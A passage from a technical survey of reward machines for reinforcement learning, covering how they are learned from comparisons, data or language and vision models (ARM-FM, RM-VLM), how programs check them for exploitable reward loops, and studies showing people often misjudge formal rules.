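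Noisy detectors would cause another problem for a learner that uses comparisons. Suppose a person compares two recordings. In the first, the agent delivers coffee, but the detector misses the coffee machine. In the second, the agent does nothing. The person correctly prefers the first, but the learner receives "office" as better than the empty sequence. If REMAP took this as a hard constraint, it would have to reward going to the office without coffee. The learner cannot distinguish this case from a human error. Weighted examples might help here too, for instance by penalising a machine for each comparison it gets wrong, but Parac and colleagues did not test this.

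They describe two other weaknesses:

- The learned machine can leave out a necessary event. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, a machine that checks only for "office" explains every attempt. It would reward the wrong behaviour if someone later opened another door.
- The search can alternate between two wrong machines. Suppose a task accepts either A or B, each example has a weight of 5, and adding a transition costs 6. Ignoring B is then cheaper than including it. As more attempts reach B, its weight rises and ILASP switches to a machine that accepts only B, and later it switches back. Each switch requires more attempts than the last, with the hundredth needing about 500 million, so this is unlikely to continue for long in practice.

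The designer also has to supply the list of propositions, along with detectors whose error rates are known.

### Learning the events as well

Language and vision models can supply propositions and detectors, as in ARM-FM and RM-VLM. Other researchers have tried to learn the events from raw data, using either an expert's actions or rewards from the environment.

An expert's actions can reveal when something important has happened. In the coffee trajectory, the expert acts differently on the two visits to cell (4, 6), so the machine state must have changed in between, and at least one of the cells the expert visited must count as an event. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses this idea but assumes the learner already knows which proposition is true in each cell. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*,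 by the same researchers, removes that assumption. A SAT solver looks for a label for each cell and a set of machine transitions that together separate every pair of histories after which the expert acts differently.

The learner still needs, in advance, a finite list of environment states, the probabilities of moving between them, a limit on the machine's size, and the probability of each expert action after every history up to some length. A person could not just state the action probabilities, so someone would have to estimate them from many demonstrations. The method finds the events and transitions but leaves the reward values to a separate step.

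The researchers tested the method on two tasks in 4 by 4 grids: patrolling four rooms, and carrying goods while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to nine steps, it recovered the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells. Even on 16 cells, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories, taking up 24.8 gigabytes. An active version, which requests preferences only about histories on which the remaining candidate machines disagree, needed 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and finished in about one hour instead of two. The researchers prove that histories of length |S|u² are always sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the limit on machine states. With 16 cells and four machine states, that is 256 steps, far more than the nine or fewer needed in the experiments.

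Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, learn from rewards instead. Each transition in their machines has a condition on the raw numbers that describe the environment, such as "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6", rather than on propositions. The learner starts with a one-state machine and trains an agent. Whenever the machine's rewards differ from those the environment gives, the learner saves that attempt as a counterexample, and a constraint solver finds the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the saved attempts.

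In one version, the user supplies the conditions. In the other, the user supplies only their general form and how many conditions each machine state may have, and the solver fills in the numbers. In the experiments, each condition was either a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, or everything outside a box. The rewards must match exactly, so this method cannot handle the random rewards that Corazza and colleagues study.

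Krug and Neider tested their learner on an enlarged Office World, with tasks that required visiting three locations in a fixed order. They also tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In their version, the car had to climb the right hill, return to the valley and almost stop, then climb the left hill. The agents learned optimal behaviour on the Office World grid and good but not optimal behaviour when positions were continuous.

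*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) replaces the constraint solver with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. One network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each of several unnamed symbols. These probabilities update a belief about the machine's state much as in Prob-IRM, except that training also adjusts the transition table. The whole model learns by predicting the rewards in recorded attempts. The designer chooses how many symbols and machine states to use.

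Their agents had to visit items on a map, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding other items. The agents received either their coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, and the results were similar for both. They generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network, especially on tasks with items to avoid. Performance changed little between 5 and 30 machine states. But Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the correct value, five, which a designer facing a new task would not know.

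### Can people read the learned events?

Krug and Neider's conditions are the easiest to read. In the continuous Office World, the limits the solver found for the first location were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and a person who knows the map can see which room a condition describes. That readability depends on a few variables with clear meanings. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so a box around a set of images would have 24,576 limits, and no one could tell from them what the images show.

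Shehab and colleagues' learner groups cells and gives each group an arbitrary number. On a small grid, a person can colour in each group and see what it represents, such as the drop-off point. The patrol task had 36 solutions that differed only in how they numbered the groups and machine states, which makes no difference to the agent. But the method has no equivalent of the coloured map for camera images. The researchers suggest that extending the method would involve learning labels from visual data, possibly with pre-trained models.

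Dewidar and Umili's symbols are harder to interpret. A person would have to look through the images that activate each symbol and guess what they have in common. Because the model is trained only to predict reward, two items that play the same role in the task can end up sharing a symbol. The larger model has 30 states and five symbols, so there are 150 transitions to check. Dewidar and Umili describe their machines as far more explainable than recurrent networks because automata are finite and compact, but they did not test whether people could understand the machines.

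Neither reward-based method helps when no reward exists yet, which is the case preference learning is meant for. However, the neural version could probably be adapted, because it can predict a reward for every step and can be trained by gradient descent. A designer could add up the predictions over each trajectory and train the model with the Bradley-Terry formula. It would then learn events, transitions and rewards from comparisons alone, though people would still have to work out what the symbols meant.

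## ARM-FM and RM-VLM: machines and events supplied by language and vision models

People can often describe a task in a sentence even if they can't draw it as a finite-state machine. A language model can turn that sentence into a reward machine before any agent has acted or anyone has compared two attempts. The events also have names that people understand, unlike the unnamed symbols that Dewidar and Umili's networks learn.

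*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, October 2025, revised March 2026) presents the most complete system of this kind. It uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on text and often on images. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, November 2026) addresses how to detect the events in images, which ARM-FM leaves out.

### How ARM-FM writes a reward machine

ARM-FM produces a machine, its propositions and its detectors as follows:

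1. A person supplies a task description, a picture of the environment and a list of the commands that a program can use to read the environment's state.
2. A foundation model, the generator, writes a reward machine in a fixed text format. Its prompt asks for as few states as possible and for rewards that guide the agent along the way.
3. Another foundation model, the critic, looks for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator revises the machine, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. A person can take the critic's place in any round.
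4. The models write a short Python function to detect each proposition and a one-line instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

In the DoorKey task, an agent on a grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The generated machine is:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | agent holds the key | has key | 0.2 |
| has key | agent no longer holds the key | no key | −0.2 |
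| has key | door is open | door open | 0.3 |
| door open | agent is at the goal | finished | 1.0 |

The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own reward, which comes only at the goal. The penalty for dropping the key equals the reward for picking it up, so the agent cannot gain by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

Most earlier work represents the machine state to the policy as an arbitrary label such as u₁. ARM-FM instead gives the policy an embedding of the state's instruction. A language model computes this list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so practice on one can help with the other.

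### What ARM-FM achieved

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested ARM-FM in four families of environments. They report the results mainly as learning curves averaged over three runs, without a table of success rates.

| Environment | Task | Baselines | Result with ARM-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid DoorKey | key, door and goal on grids of several sizes | the same agent without a machine, with or without a curiosity bonus; a language model choosing the actions | higher reward at every size, on fixed and random maps |
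| Three harder MiniGrid tasks | two locked doors in sequence, a blocked door, a hidden key | the same | near-perfect reward; baselines made no progress |
| Craftium | mine a diamond in a 3D world like Minecraft | the same agent without a machine | consistently completed the sequence; baseline made minimal progress |
| Meta-World | five tasks for a simulated robot arm | the same agent with only a final reward | higher success rates on most tasks |
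| XLand-MiniGrid | up to ten grid tasks learned at once | no machine rewards, no instruction embeddings, or neither | only the full method kept a high success rate with ten tasks |

These results show that a language model can write intermediate rewards that make hard tasks learnable. They are weaker evidence that the reward machine format itself helps, because most baselines received no intermediate rewards. The researchers replaced Meta-World's hand-designed dense rewards with a reward for success only. They also did not compare ARM-FM with systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes ordinary reward code.

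In the transfer test, run in XLand-MiniGrid, an agent trained on tasks A and B received a new machine for task C and solved it without further training. The subtasks in C resembled ones the agent had practised. The embeddings make this transfer possible, but this is one demonstration in one environment. Creus Castanver and colleagues describe it as generalising to new combinations of subtasks rather than to new domains.

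#### How often the machines were right

To test the drafts, the researchers had open-weight models of various sizes write machines, detectors and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models were correct much more often. Some models had uneven abilities. Mistral-Small, for example, was better at writing machines than detector code. Another language model judged correctness, without human corrections. It belonged to the same Qwen family as one of the strongest generators, so it may have been too generous to that model.

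For the other environments GPT-4o wrote the machines, and people corrected them in three of the seven groups of tasks that the paper lists:

- In a MiniGrid task with a locked door, the draft did not allow for the agent dropping the key. A person pointed this out and the model added the transition.
- In the hidden-key task, the draft gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
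- In Meta-World, the robot learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. A person rescaled some of the rewards and left the events unchanged.

GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, which would probably need fewer corrections. But both the critic and the people missed some of the mistakes. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that a machine's extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop of machine states has a positive total reward and the final reward is large enough. They write that all their machines meet the loop condition. But in the machine they print for Meta-World, the robot earns 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then loses 0.40 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each pass through this loop therefore earns 0.20, a violation that a standard graph algorithm could have found.

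The detectors can be wrong too. In the task with two locked doors, the function for "entered the goal room" tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns. This test, labeled an "example check" in a code comment, would fail on a map with the goal room elsewhere.

Most detectors in ARM-FM are simpler and more reliable. For instance, the "has key" function reads the simulator variable that stores what the agent is carrying, but a physical robot has no such variable.

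### RM-VLM: detecting events in images

RM-VLM detects events with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Parac and Ardon show the model each recorded image and ask a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They also include two reference images, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. In one environment, where the events are pickups, they instead show it the whole recording and ask when each object disappears. Querying such a large model at every step while an agent acts would be too slow, so they train a small image classifier on its answers.

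A language model first writes one list of propositions for all tasks in an environment, so the answers about each image can be used for every task. It then splits each task into independent subtasks and writes a small reward machine for each, and a program combines these machines. Parac and Ardon used the same open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, for language and vision.

Like Prob-IRM, RM-VLM maintains a machine-state belief. It also uses knowledge about the environment in two ways to limit false transitions.

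Some of this knowledge is about preconditions. In the robot environment, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so the machine has a separate state for "unlocked" even if the task description does not mention locks. If the belief is that the drawer is still locked, a false "drawer open" detection cannot complete the task.

The rest concerns which propositions can be true together. On a grid where every object has a colour and a shape, detecting "red" without a shape must be a mistake. Parac and Ardon give the example of an agent that must reach a red object on a grid with 64 cells and six objects. Each detector picks up a true proposition 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If only the "red" detector fires, the belief gives a probability of about 6% that the task is finished. If "red" and "circle" both fire, the probability is about 84%. A program that trusted every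 detection would treat the task as finished in both cases.

#### The reward under uncertainty

Prob-IRM pays for increases in the probability of success, which works when a task can only succeed once. RM-VLM also handles repeated and intermediate rewards. It keeps two numbers for each machine state u at time t: b_t(u), the probability that the machine is in u, and A_t(u), the average reward the machine would have paid so far if it is now in u. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total:

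r_t = Σᵤ b_t(u) A_t(u) − Σᵤ b_{t−1}(u) A_{t−1}(u)

To update A_t(u′), the program takes each state u that the machine could have come from and adds A_{t−1}(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. It then averages these sums, weighting each by its probability given the latest detections.

Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it visits a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. It has certainly visited the first two, has earned nothing so far, and now appears to reach the blue one. The belief assigns 80% probability to the cycle being complete and 20% to the agent still looking for blue. The average reward so far is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the agent receives the expected total, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If later images raise the probability of a completed cycle to 90%, it receives another 0.1. If they instead lower it to 50%, it loses 0.3. A false alarm that later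 images correct therefore has little effect on the total, although it can still mislead the agent for a few steps.

RM-VLM adds a progress reward because the agent may take many steps between events. A program gives each machine state a value that rises towards the end of the task. With a discount of 0.9 per transition and a reward of 1 for finishing, the three working states of a one-time version of the triangle task have values of about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. One variant, RM-VLM+GVL, also uses the vision-language model to estimate how close each image is to the next event. If the agent is halfway to the red triangle, the value is about 0.77, roughly halfway between the first two. The progress reward is the change in this value, with a small discount.

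### Results in three environments

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM in GeoGrid, an 8 by 8 grid with coloured shapes; OGBench-Scene, where a simulated robot arm operates a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and MiniWorld-Pickup, where an agent collects objects in a 3D room seen in first person. Agents learned from recorded attempts. The baselines were an agent that imitated the recordings and two that used a vision-language model without a reward machine, one to estimate progress on the whole task and one to judge whether it was complete. These baselines had a recurrent network as memory in tasks where the image does not show which subtasks are done.

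The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. The last column shows RM-VLM with correct event labels in place of the model's answers.

| Environment | Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | the same, repeatedly* | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
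| | three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OGBench-Scene | open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| | put cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | cube in drawer and open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
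| | three balls in order, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| | ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

*Completed cycles, relative to an agent with correct labels.

Detection errors made a large difference on only one task, closing and locking the drawer and window. Even on that task, another learning algorithm reached 0.92 using RM-VLM's rewards, though it did worse on the two cube tasks. The progress estimates in RM-VLM+GVL had little effect on final success.

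Much of the advantage over the baselines probably comes from memory. When the vision-language model estimated progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from shuffled images, its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order. Splitting the recording where the agent reached the triangle raised this to 0.99. By contrast, splitting an either-or task into two separate questions made little difference (0.93 and 0.94).

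The recordings may have made learning easier than it would be on a new task. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, they came from a program that followed the correct reward machines and headed for a suitable next object 70% and 90% of the time, respectively, so the agents saw many correct sequences, mixed with attempts at other tasks.

#### When detectors fail

The detectors were very accurate in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup but much less so in OGBench-Scene. There, the model's answers about whether the window was fully open were correct for 59% of images, while always answering "no" would have been correct for 64%. Based on its precision and recall, one "open" detection from the classifier trained on these answers multiplies the odds that the window is open by only about 1.25.

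RM-VLM still opened the drawer and window in 98% of attempts. An agent that treated every detection as correct succeeded in 59%, and one with a simpler belief, similar to that of Prob-IRM, succeeded in 49%. But the comparison agents' machines also lacked the extra states for preconditions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of those states from the effect of the rules about which propositions can be true together.

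A controlled test in GeoGrid gives clearer evidence, because all three methods used the same machine. Parac and Ardon flipped each correct label with a fixed probability while training agents to visit all six objects in order of colour:

| Labels flipped | Every detection trusted | Simpler belief | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
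| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Knowing which propositions can be true together helps a lot, but a 5% error rate still halves the agent's success. These errors were also independent, but errors from a camera-based detector may be correlated.

The belief update needs each detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms, which Parac and Ardon estimate from trajectories with ground-truth labels. The estimates don't have to be exact. In their test, assuming half the true error rate did no harm, and assuming double the rate lowered success by only 0.02 when 2% of labels were wrong. But when 5% were wrong, assuming double the rate lowered success from 0.52 to zero, because the belief became too uncertain for the agent to learn from.

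### Which hand-built parts remain

Experts wrote the propositions, the machines and the rules about which propositions can be true together for RM-VLM's policy experiments. Parac and Ardon tested the language model's versions separately, with ten runs for each of the 12 tasks. Given the experts' propositions, the model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' in all 120 runs. With its own propositions it did so in 114, and the other six machines were malformed, a fault that a program can detect. Its rules matched the experts' in 119 of 120 runs. These results suggest that generated parts would have worked almost as well in the policy experiments, though an end-to-end test would be more convincing.

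The prompts also contain a good deal of expert knowledge. People described the physical constraints of each environment and gave some instructions for designing the machine, such as connecting the last required visit in GeoGrid directly to the accepting state. Splitting tasks into subtasks was also important. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten runs on each of three OGBench-Scene tasks, where it had to cover several possible orders.

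| Part | ARM-FM | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | language model | language model in a separate test; experts for training agents |
| Machine structure | language model, with some human corrections | language model in a separate test; experts for training agents |
| Event detectors | generated code that reads the simulator | vision-language model that reads images, with two reference images per question in two environments |
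| Detector error rates | not used | people or a simulator must supply correct labels |
| Knowledge of the environment | description and list of commands | description and physical constraints |
| Reward values | language model; a person rescaled some | fixed by the prompt, mainly 1 for completing the task |

ARM-FM therefore automates more of the design, while RM-VLM removes the need for detectors that read the simulator's internal state. If the two were combined, people would still have to supply a task description, some facts about the environment and a small set of labelled images, none of which requires pairwise preferences.

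### What preferences could still add

A sentence can leave out requirements, and a model can misread it, so people may still need to correct the result. As of December 2026, no published system appears to use people's pairwise comparisons to correct a generated reward machine. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes two related systems, Text2Reward and REvolve, that use human feedback to improve another kind of generated reward, code written by a language model.

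#### Correcting a wrong draft

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) is the closest match. It learns DFAs for agents in Minecraft. A language model chooses propositions from a list of 1,429 that the game can already detect, then uses the user's instruction to answer membership queries. People can provide counterexamples when the resulting DFA is wrong. They gave eight counterexamples for "sleep at night", five for "mine only at night" and four for "stay in the windswept forest". The final DFAs had nine, five and two states, respectively.

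CEDAR's agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleep rule in all five trials, while agents that wrote their own code never did both. But Chen and colleagues report using no human counterexamples in this comparison, so it does not measure how much such corrections help. They also warn that a wrong counterexample can lead to a wrong DFA, but they did not test how often this happens.

Comparisons could make such corrections easier, because a program could choose the sequences and the person would only have to pick one. For example, the loop in ARM-FM's Meta-World machine lets a robot earn 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 by grasping and dropping the object eight times, while a robot that carries it close to the goal earns 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.4. Almost anyone would prefer the second attempt, which would reveal the error. The program could then search for a small change to the machine that fixes the ranking.

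The program would first have to find an informative pair of attempts. It could take them from the agent's training, since an agent that exploits a mistake in the machine will produce examples of it. Mistakes in the detectors would be harder to correct this way, because they can make a correct preference contradict a correct machine.

#### Choosing between readings of an instruction

Suppose a user tells a robot to deliver every object it picks up. This could mean that each pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery, or that the robot must also deliver each object before picking up the next. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the first reading, so asking the user whether it is acceptable shows which reading they meant.

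Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a learner on this idea. The learner considers formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. It picks two formulas that fit the answers so far, finds a sequence on which they disagree and asks whether that sequence is acceptable, so each answer eliminates at least one formula. In tests on 36 target formulas, the full version of the learner always found a correct one. After receiving labels for ten initial sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 further answers when it could ask about any sequence. In Office World and three other environments, where it asked only about sequences that could happen there, it needed an average of 2.5. A program gave all the answers without mistakes, and the targets were small, with at most three propositions each.

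The learner can also use hints about what the user wants. It still found every target when it used wrong hints only to decide which candidates to compare first. But its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%, depending on the type of hint and the environment, when it used them to exclude candidates. A reward machine drafted by a language model is therefore probably safer to use for choosing the first comparisons than for ruling out candidates.

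Roy and Huang ask for labels rather than comparisons, and labels may be better for this purpose. Suppose the user prefers "pickup, deliver, pickup, deliver" to "pickup, pickup, deliver". Under the membership-respecting rule of Shah and colleagues, this preference fits both the strict reading and the loose one, since the user may find both sequences acceptable but like the first better. With the probabilities from the earlier coffee example, it would favour the strict reading by only 1.8 to 1. Asking whether the second sequence is acceptable would decide between the readings. Comparisons are more useful when two readings rank the same pair in opposite orders.

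#### Setting the reward values

Preferences may be most useful once the structure of the machine is settled. The Meta-World machine has nine non-zero rewards. If nₖ is the number of times an attempt triggers transition k and rₖ is the reward for that transition, the total reward is

R = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n₉r₉.

Putting these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a logistic regression with nine unknowns. Fitting it should take far fewer comparisons than fitting a neural reward model with thousands or millions of unknowns.

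The attempts with totals of 1.6 and 1.4 show how this would work. The formula gives a probability of 0.45 that a person prefers the attempt with the lower total, in which the robot carries the object towards the goal. If the person does prefer it, one training step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the rewards as follows:

| Event | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| robot approaches the object | 0.20 | 0.16 |
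| robot grasps it | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| robot lets go | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| object gets close to the goal | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Grasping and dropping the object now earns about 0.08 per loop instead of 0.20, and the predicted probability of the person's choice rises to 0.67. After a few more comparisons of this kind, the loop would no longer earn a positive reward.

Comparisons cannot determine every value. For example, if every attempt in the data approaches the object exactly once, the reward for approaching cancels out of every comparison. The formula also assumes that people compare total rewards, but the experiments by Knox and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

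Some rewards exist to help the agent learn rather than to express what people want. In Meta-World, a person rescaled the rewards because the robot had stopped improving after it learned to grasp the object. If the original reward machine already gave more reward for carrying the object than for holding it, people's comparisons would have matched that ranking, and the robot would still have been stuck.

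## Whether people can check a reward they can read

Tuning a reward machine's values does little good if its structure is wrong and nobody notices. Advocates argue that mistakes are easier to find in a reward machine than in a neural reward model, which gives scores without reasons. A program could check the machine, an expert could read it, or an ordinary user could judge whether it rewards what they want. Programs check these machines well, but experiments on similar rules suggest that both experts and ordinary users often misjudge them.

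### What a program can check

Suppose a robot should bring one cup of coffee to an office, and an engineer writes this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | robot picks up a cup | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | coffee delivered | waiting | 1 |

The second transition returns the machine to its initial state, so the robot can earn another 1 for every further delivery. A program can find this loop by calculating the highest total reward with which the machine can reach each state, first with no transitions, then with at most one, and so on:

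| Transitions, at most | Best total at "waiting" | Best total at "carrying" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not reachable |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

In a machine with two states, a path that never repeats a state has at most one transition. The total at "waiting" rises when the program allows a second transition, so the better path must contain a loop that earns a positive reward. In general, a machine with n states has such a loop if any total improves when the program raises the limit from n − 1 to n transitions. This check is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, better known for finding shortest paths. It's fast enough for large machines, since a machine with 1,024 states and 11 inputs needs at most about 11.5 million simple updates.

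The search covers every possible sequence of events, which test runs cannot do. However, the engineer still has to decide whether a loop is a mistake. If the robot is supposed to deliver coffee all day, the machine above is correct. Here the engineer wanted one delivery, so the second transition should lead to a terminal state. With that change, the totals stop rising and the machine passes.

Programs can also check specific requirements. To test whether the robot could earn a reward without picking up a cup, a program can delete the pickup transition and check whether the machine can still reach a transition with a reward.

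But these checks don't test whether a detector fires only when the event it is named after happens. Suppose the "coffee delivered" detector is a camera that fires whenever there is a cup on the desk, even an empty one. The corrected machine still passes every check, because its states, transitions and rewards haven't changed. If a delivery takes 20 steps, five of them to fill the cup, a robot that skips the filling gets its reward after 15. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the discounted reward is 0.86 for an empty cup and 0.82 for a full one, so training favours the empty cup. Prob-IRM can allow for a detector that makes random errors, but this one makes the same error every time.

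*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar qualification about LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into a logical formula and computes a robot plan that satisfies it. The plan is correct only relative to the formula, its grounding and the system's model of the robot's actions. Someone still has to check whether the formula and the objects it refers to match what the user meant.

### How well do people validate formal rules?

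No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can validate reward machines. The closest studies use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about when measured quantities must satisfy conditions. One such rule is "from time 0 to time 30, always stay to the left of column 5".

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. No paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors. The researchers then recruited 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

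Participants saw a map from a game of capture the flag and a rule for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow it. Each person judged 30 cases. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

Participants were correct in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but they were very confident even when they were wrong.

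Participants also tended to make the more dangerous kind of mistake, which was to accept a rule that allowed a loss. They were usually wrong about these rules, though usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, but a rule is valid only if every plan it allows wins.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making people work through examples before answering would help. The 55 participants each judged ten rules for a robot that had to reach a target within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

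One group answered "valid" or "invalid" directly. The other two first had to draw paths that followed the rule, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
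| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but each group had only 13 to 15 people. A study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, so drawing paths may still help a little. No group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong.

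The paths show two problems. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the rule, so some people had misunderstood or ignored part of it. But on invalid rules, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to come with paths that followed the rule. These participants could apply the rule to an example, but they probably drew three winning paths and overlooked a losing one. One participant described a more promising strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for a way it could.

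### Do experts misread formulas too?

Neither STL study appears to have been directly replicated, but research on linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events without exact times, has found related errors. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who had learned LTL judged whether a single sequence satisfied a formula. This is easier than judging every sequence a rule allows, and Siu and colleagues found in a reanalysis that people did better at it. Even so, one group of students was not right significantly more often than wrong about sequences that violated the formula.

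Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, collected over 3,000 responses in three years and sorted the errors into 14 categories. Their participants included novices, university students and people attending a research symposium, and all of these groups made mistakes. Two of the misconceptions concern order and repetition, which are also what reward machines are meant to capture:

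- Some people think that "eventually red and eventually green" requires red to come first. The formula allows either order.
- To express "red is on exactly once", some people write a formula that means "at some point red is on, and after that it is never on again". This also allows red to have been on earlier.

The second mistake might be easier to notice in a state diagram. A machine for "exactly once" needs three states: "not yet", "once" and "too many times". A reader can follow the arrows for a second red light and see whether they lead to "too many times". With a formula, the reader has to work out these states mentally.

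The STL rules were harder to read than the coffee machine in other ways too. Hurley and colleagues' rules had 43 to 97 symbols and described areas of the map by their coordinates, so participants had to work out geometry as well as logic. But simpler rules may not solve the problem. Siu and colleagues used rules with as few as 17 symbols and found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy. Their decision trees didn't help either, although a tree has no loops and is only a rough substitute for a state diagram.

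Reward machines have a further difficulty that these studies did not test. An STL rule either allows or forbids a plan, but an agent trained with a reward machine looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward, so a reader has to add up the rewards along different paths to predict what it will do. The loop in ARM-FM's Meta-World machine, for example, is hard to spot because every transition looks sensible by itself. We therefore can't use the STL results to estimate how often people would misjudge a reward machine, but they are a good reason not to assume that people can check one just because its diagram has only a few labelled arrows.

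### Judging examples instead of rules

A user could instead judge examples selected by a program to expose mistakes. Prasad, Austen and colleagues presented such a tool, PICK, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (ECOOP, a programming conference, 2026). A language model turns the user's description into several candidate rules, usually about four. A program then finds examples on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK drops a candidate once two answers count against it.

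Roy and Huang's learner also asks about examples that separate candidates, but a program answered its questions. Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with people. One experiment used regular expressions, which are patterns that a piece of text must match, and another used access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a file or other resource. Each experiment had 50 people per condition. The table gives accuracy averaged over the problems:

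| Task | Inspected the candidate rules | Judged examples and could see the rules | Judged examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (four problems) | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Access-control policies (three problems) | 44% | 65% | 67% |

On five of the seven problems, at least one version of PICK was significantly better than inspection. Seeing the rules as well made no significant difference. Experience did not make inspection reliable. Thirteen of the people who inspected regular expressions said they used them regularly, but none of these 13 solved both of the problems that their group found hardest.

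One of those two problems had no correct candidate, so the right response was to reject them all. Only 26% of the people who inspected the rules did so, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. Part of this gap may come from how PICK works, because a few careless answers can also eliminate every candidate. On the access-control problems, where one candidate was correct, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to end up with no policy. Ending up with no policy is usually safer than accepting a wrong rule, because the user knows that something needs another look.

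In a third experiment, novices used PICK to find LTL formulas and were correct 56% of the time. People with LTL training had scored 43% and 44% on the same problems in two earlier studies. However, the trained people wrote their own formulas, while the novices chose from a list that contained a correct one.

PICK's method should also suit reward machines, because a program can compute a sequence on which two finite-state machines differ. For instance, the original coffee machine and the corrected one give different rewards for "pickup, delivered, pickup, delivered". A user could decide whether the second delivery should earn anything without looking at either diagram. But the user would have to see a recording to notice the camera's mistake with the empty cup, because a written list of events would still contain "delivered".

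### Reward trees

Two older projects learned another kind of readable reward, a decision tree, from comparisons. A reward tree applies a series of tests to the current step, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and the results lead to a leaf with a reward.

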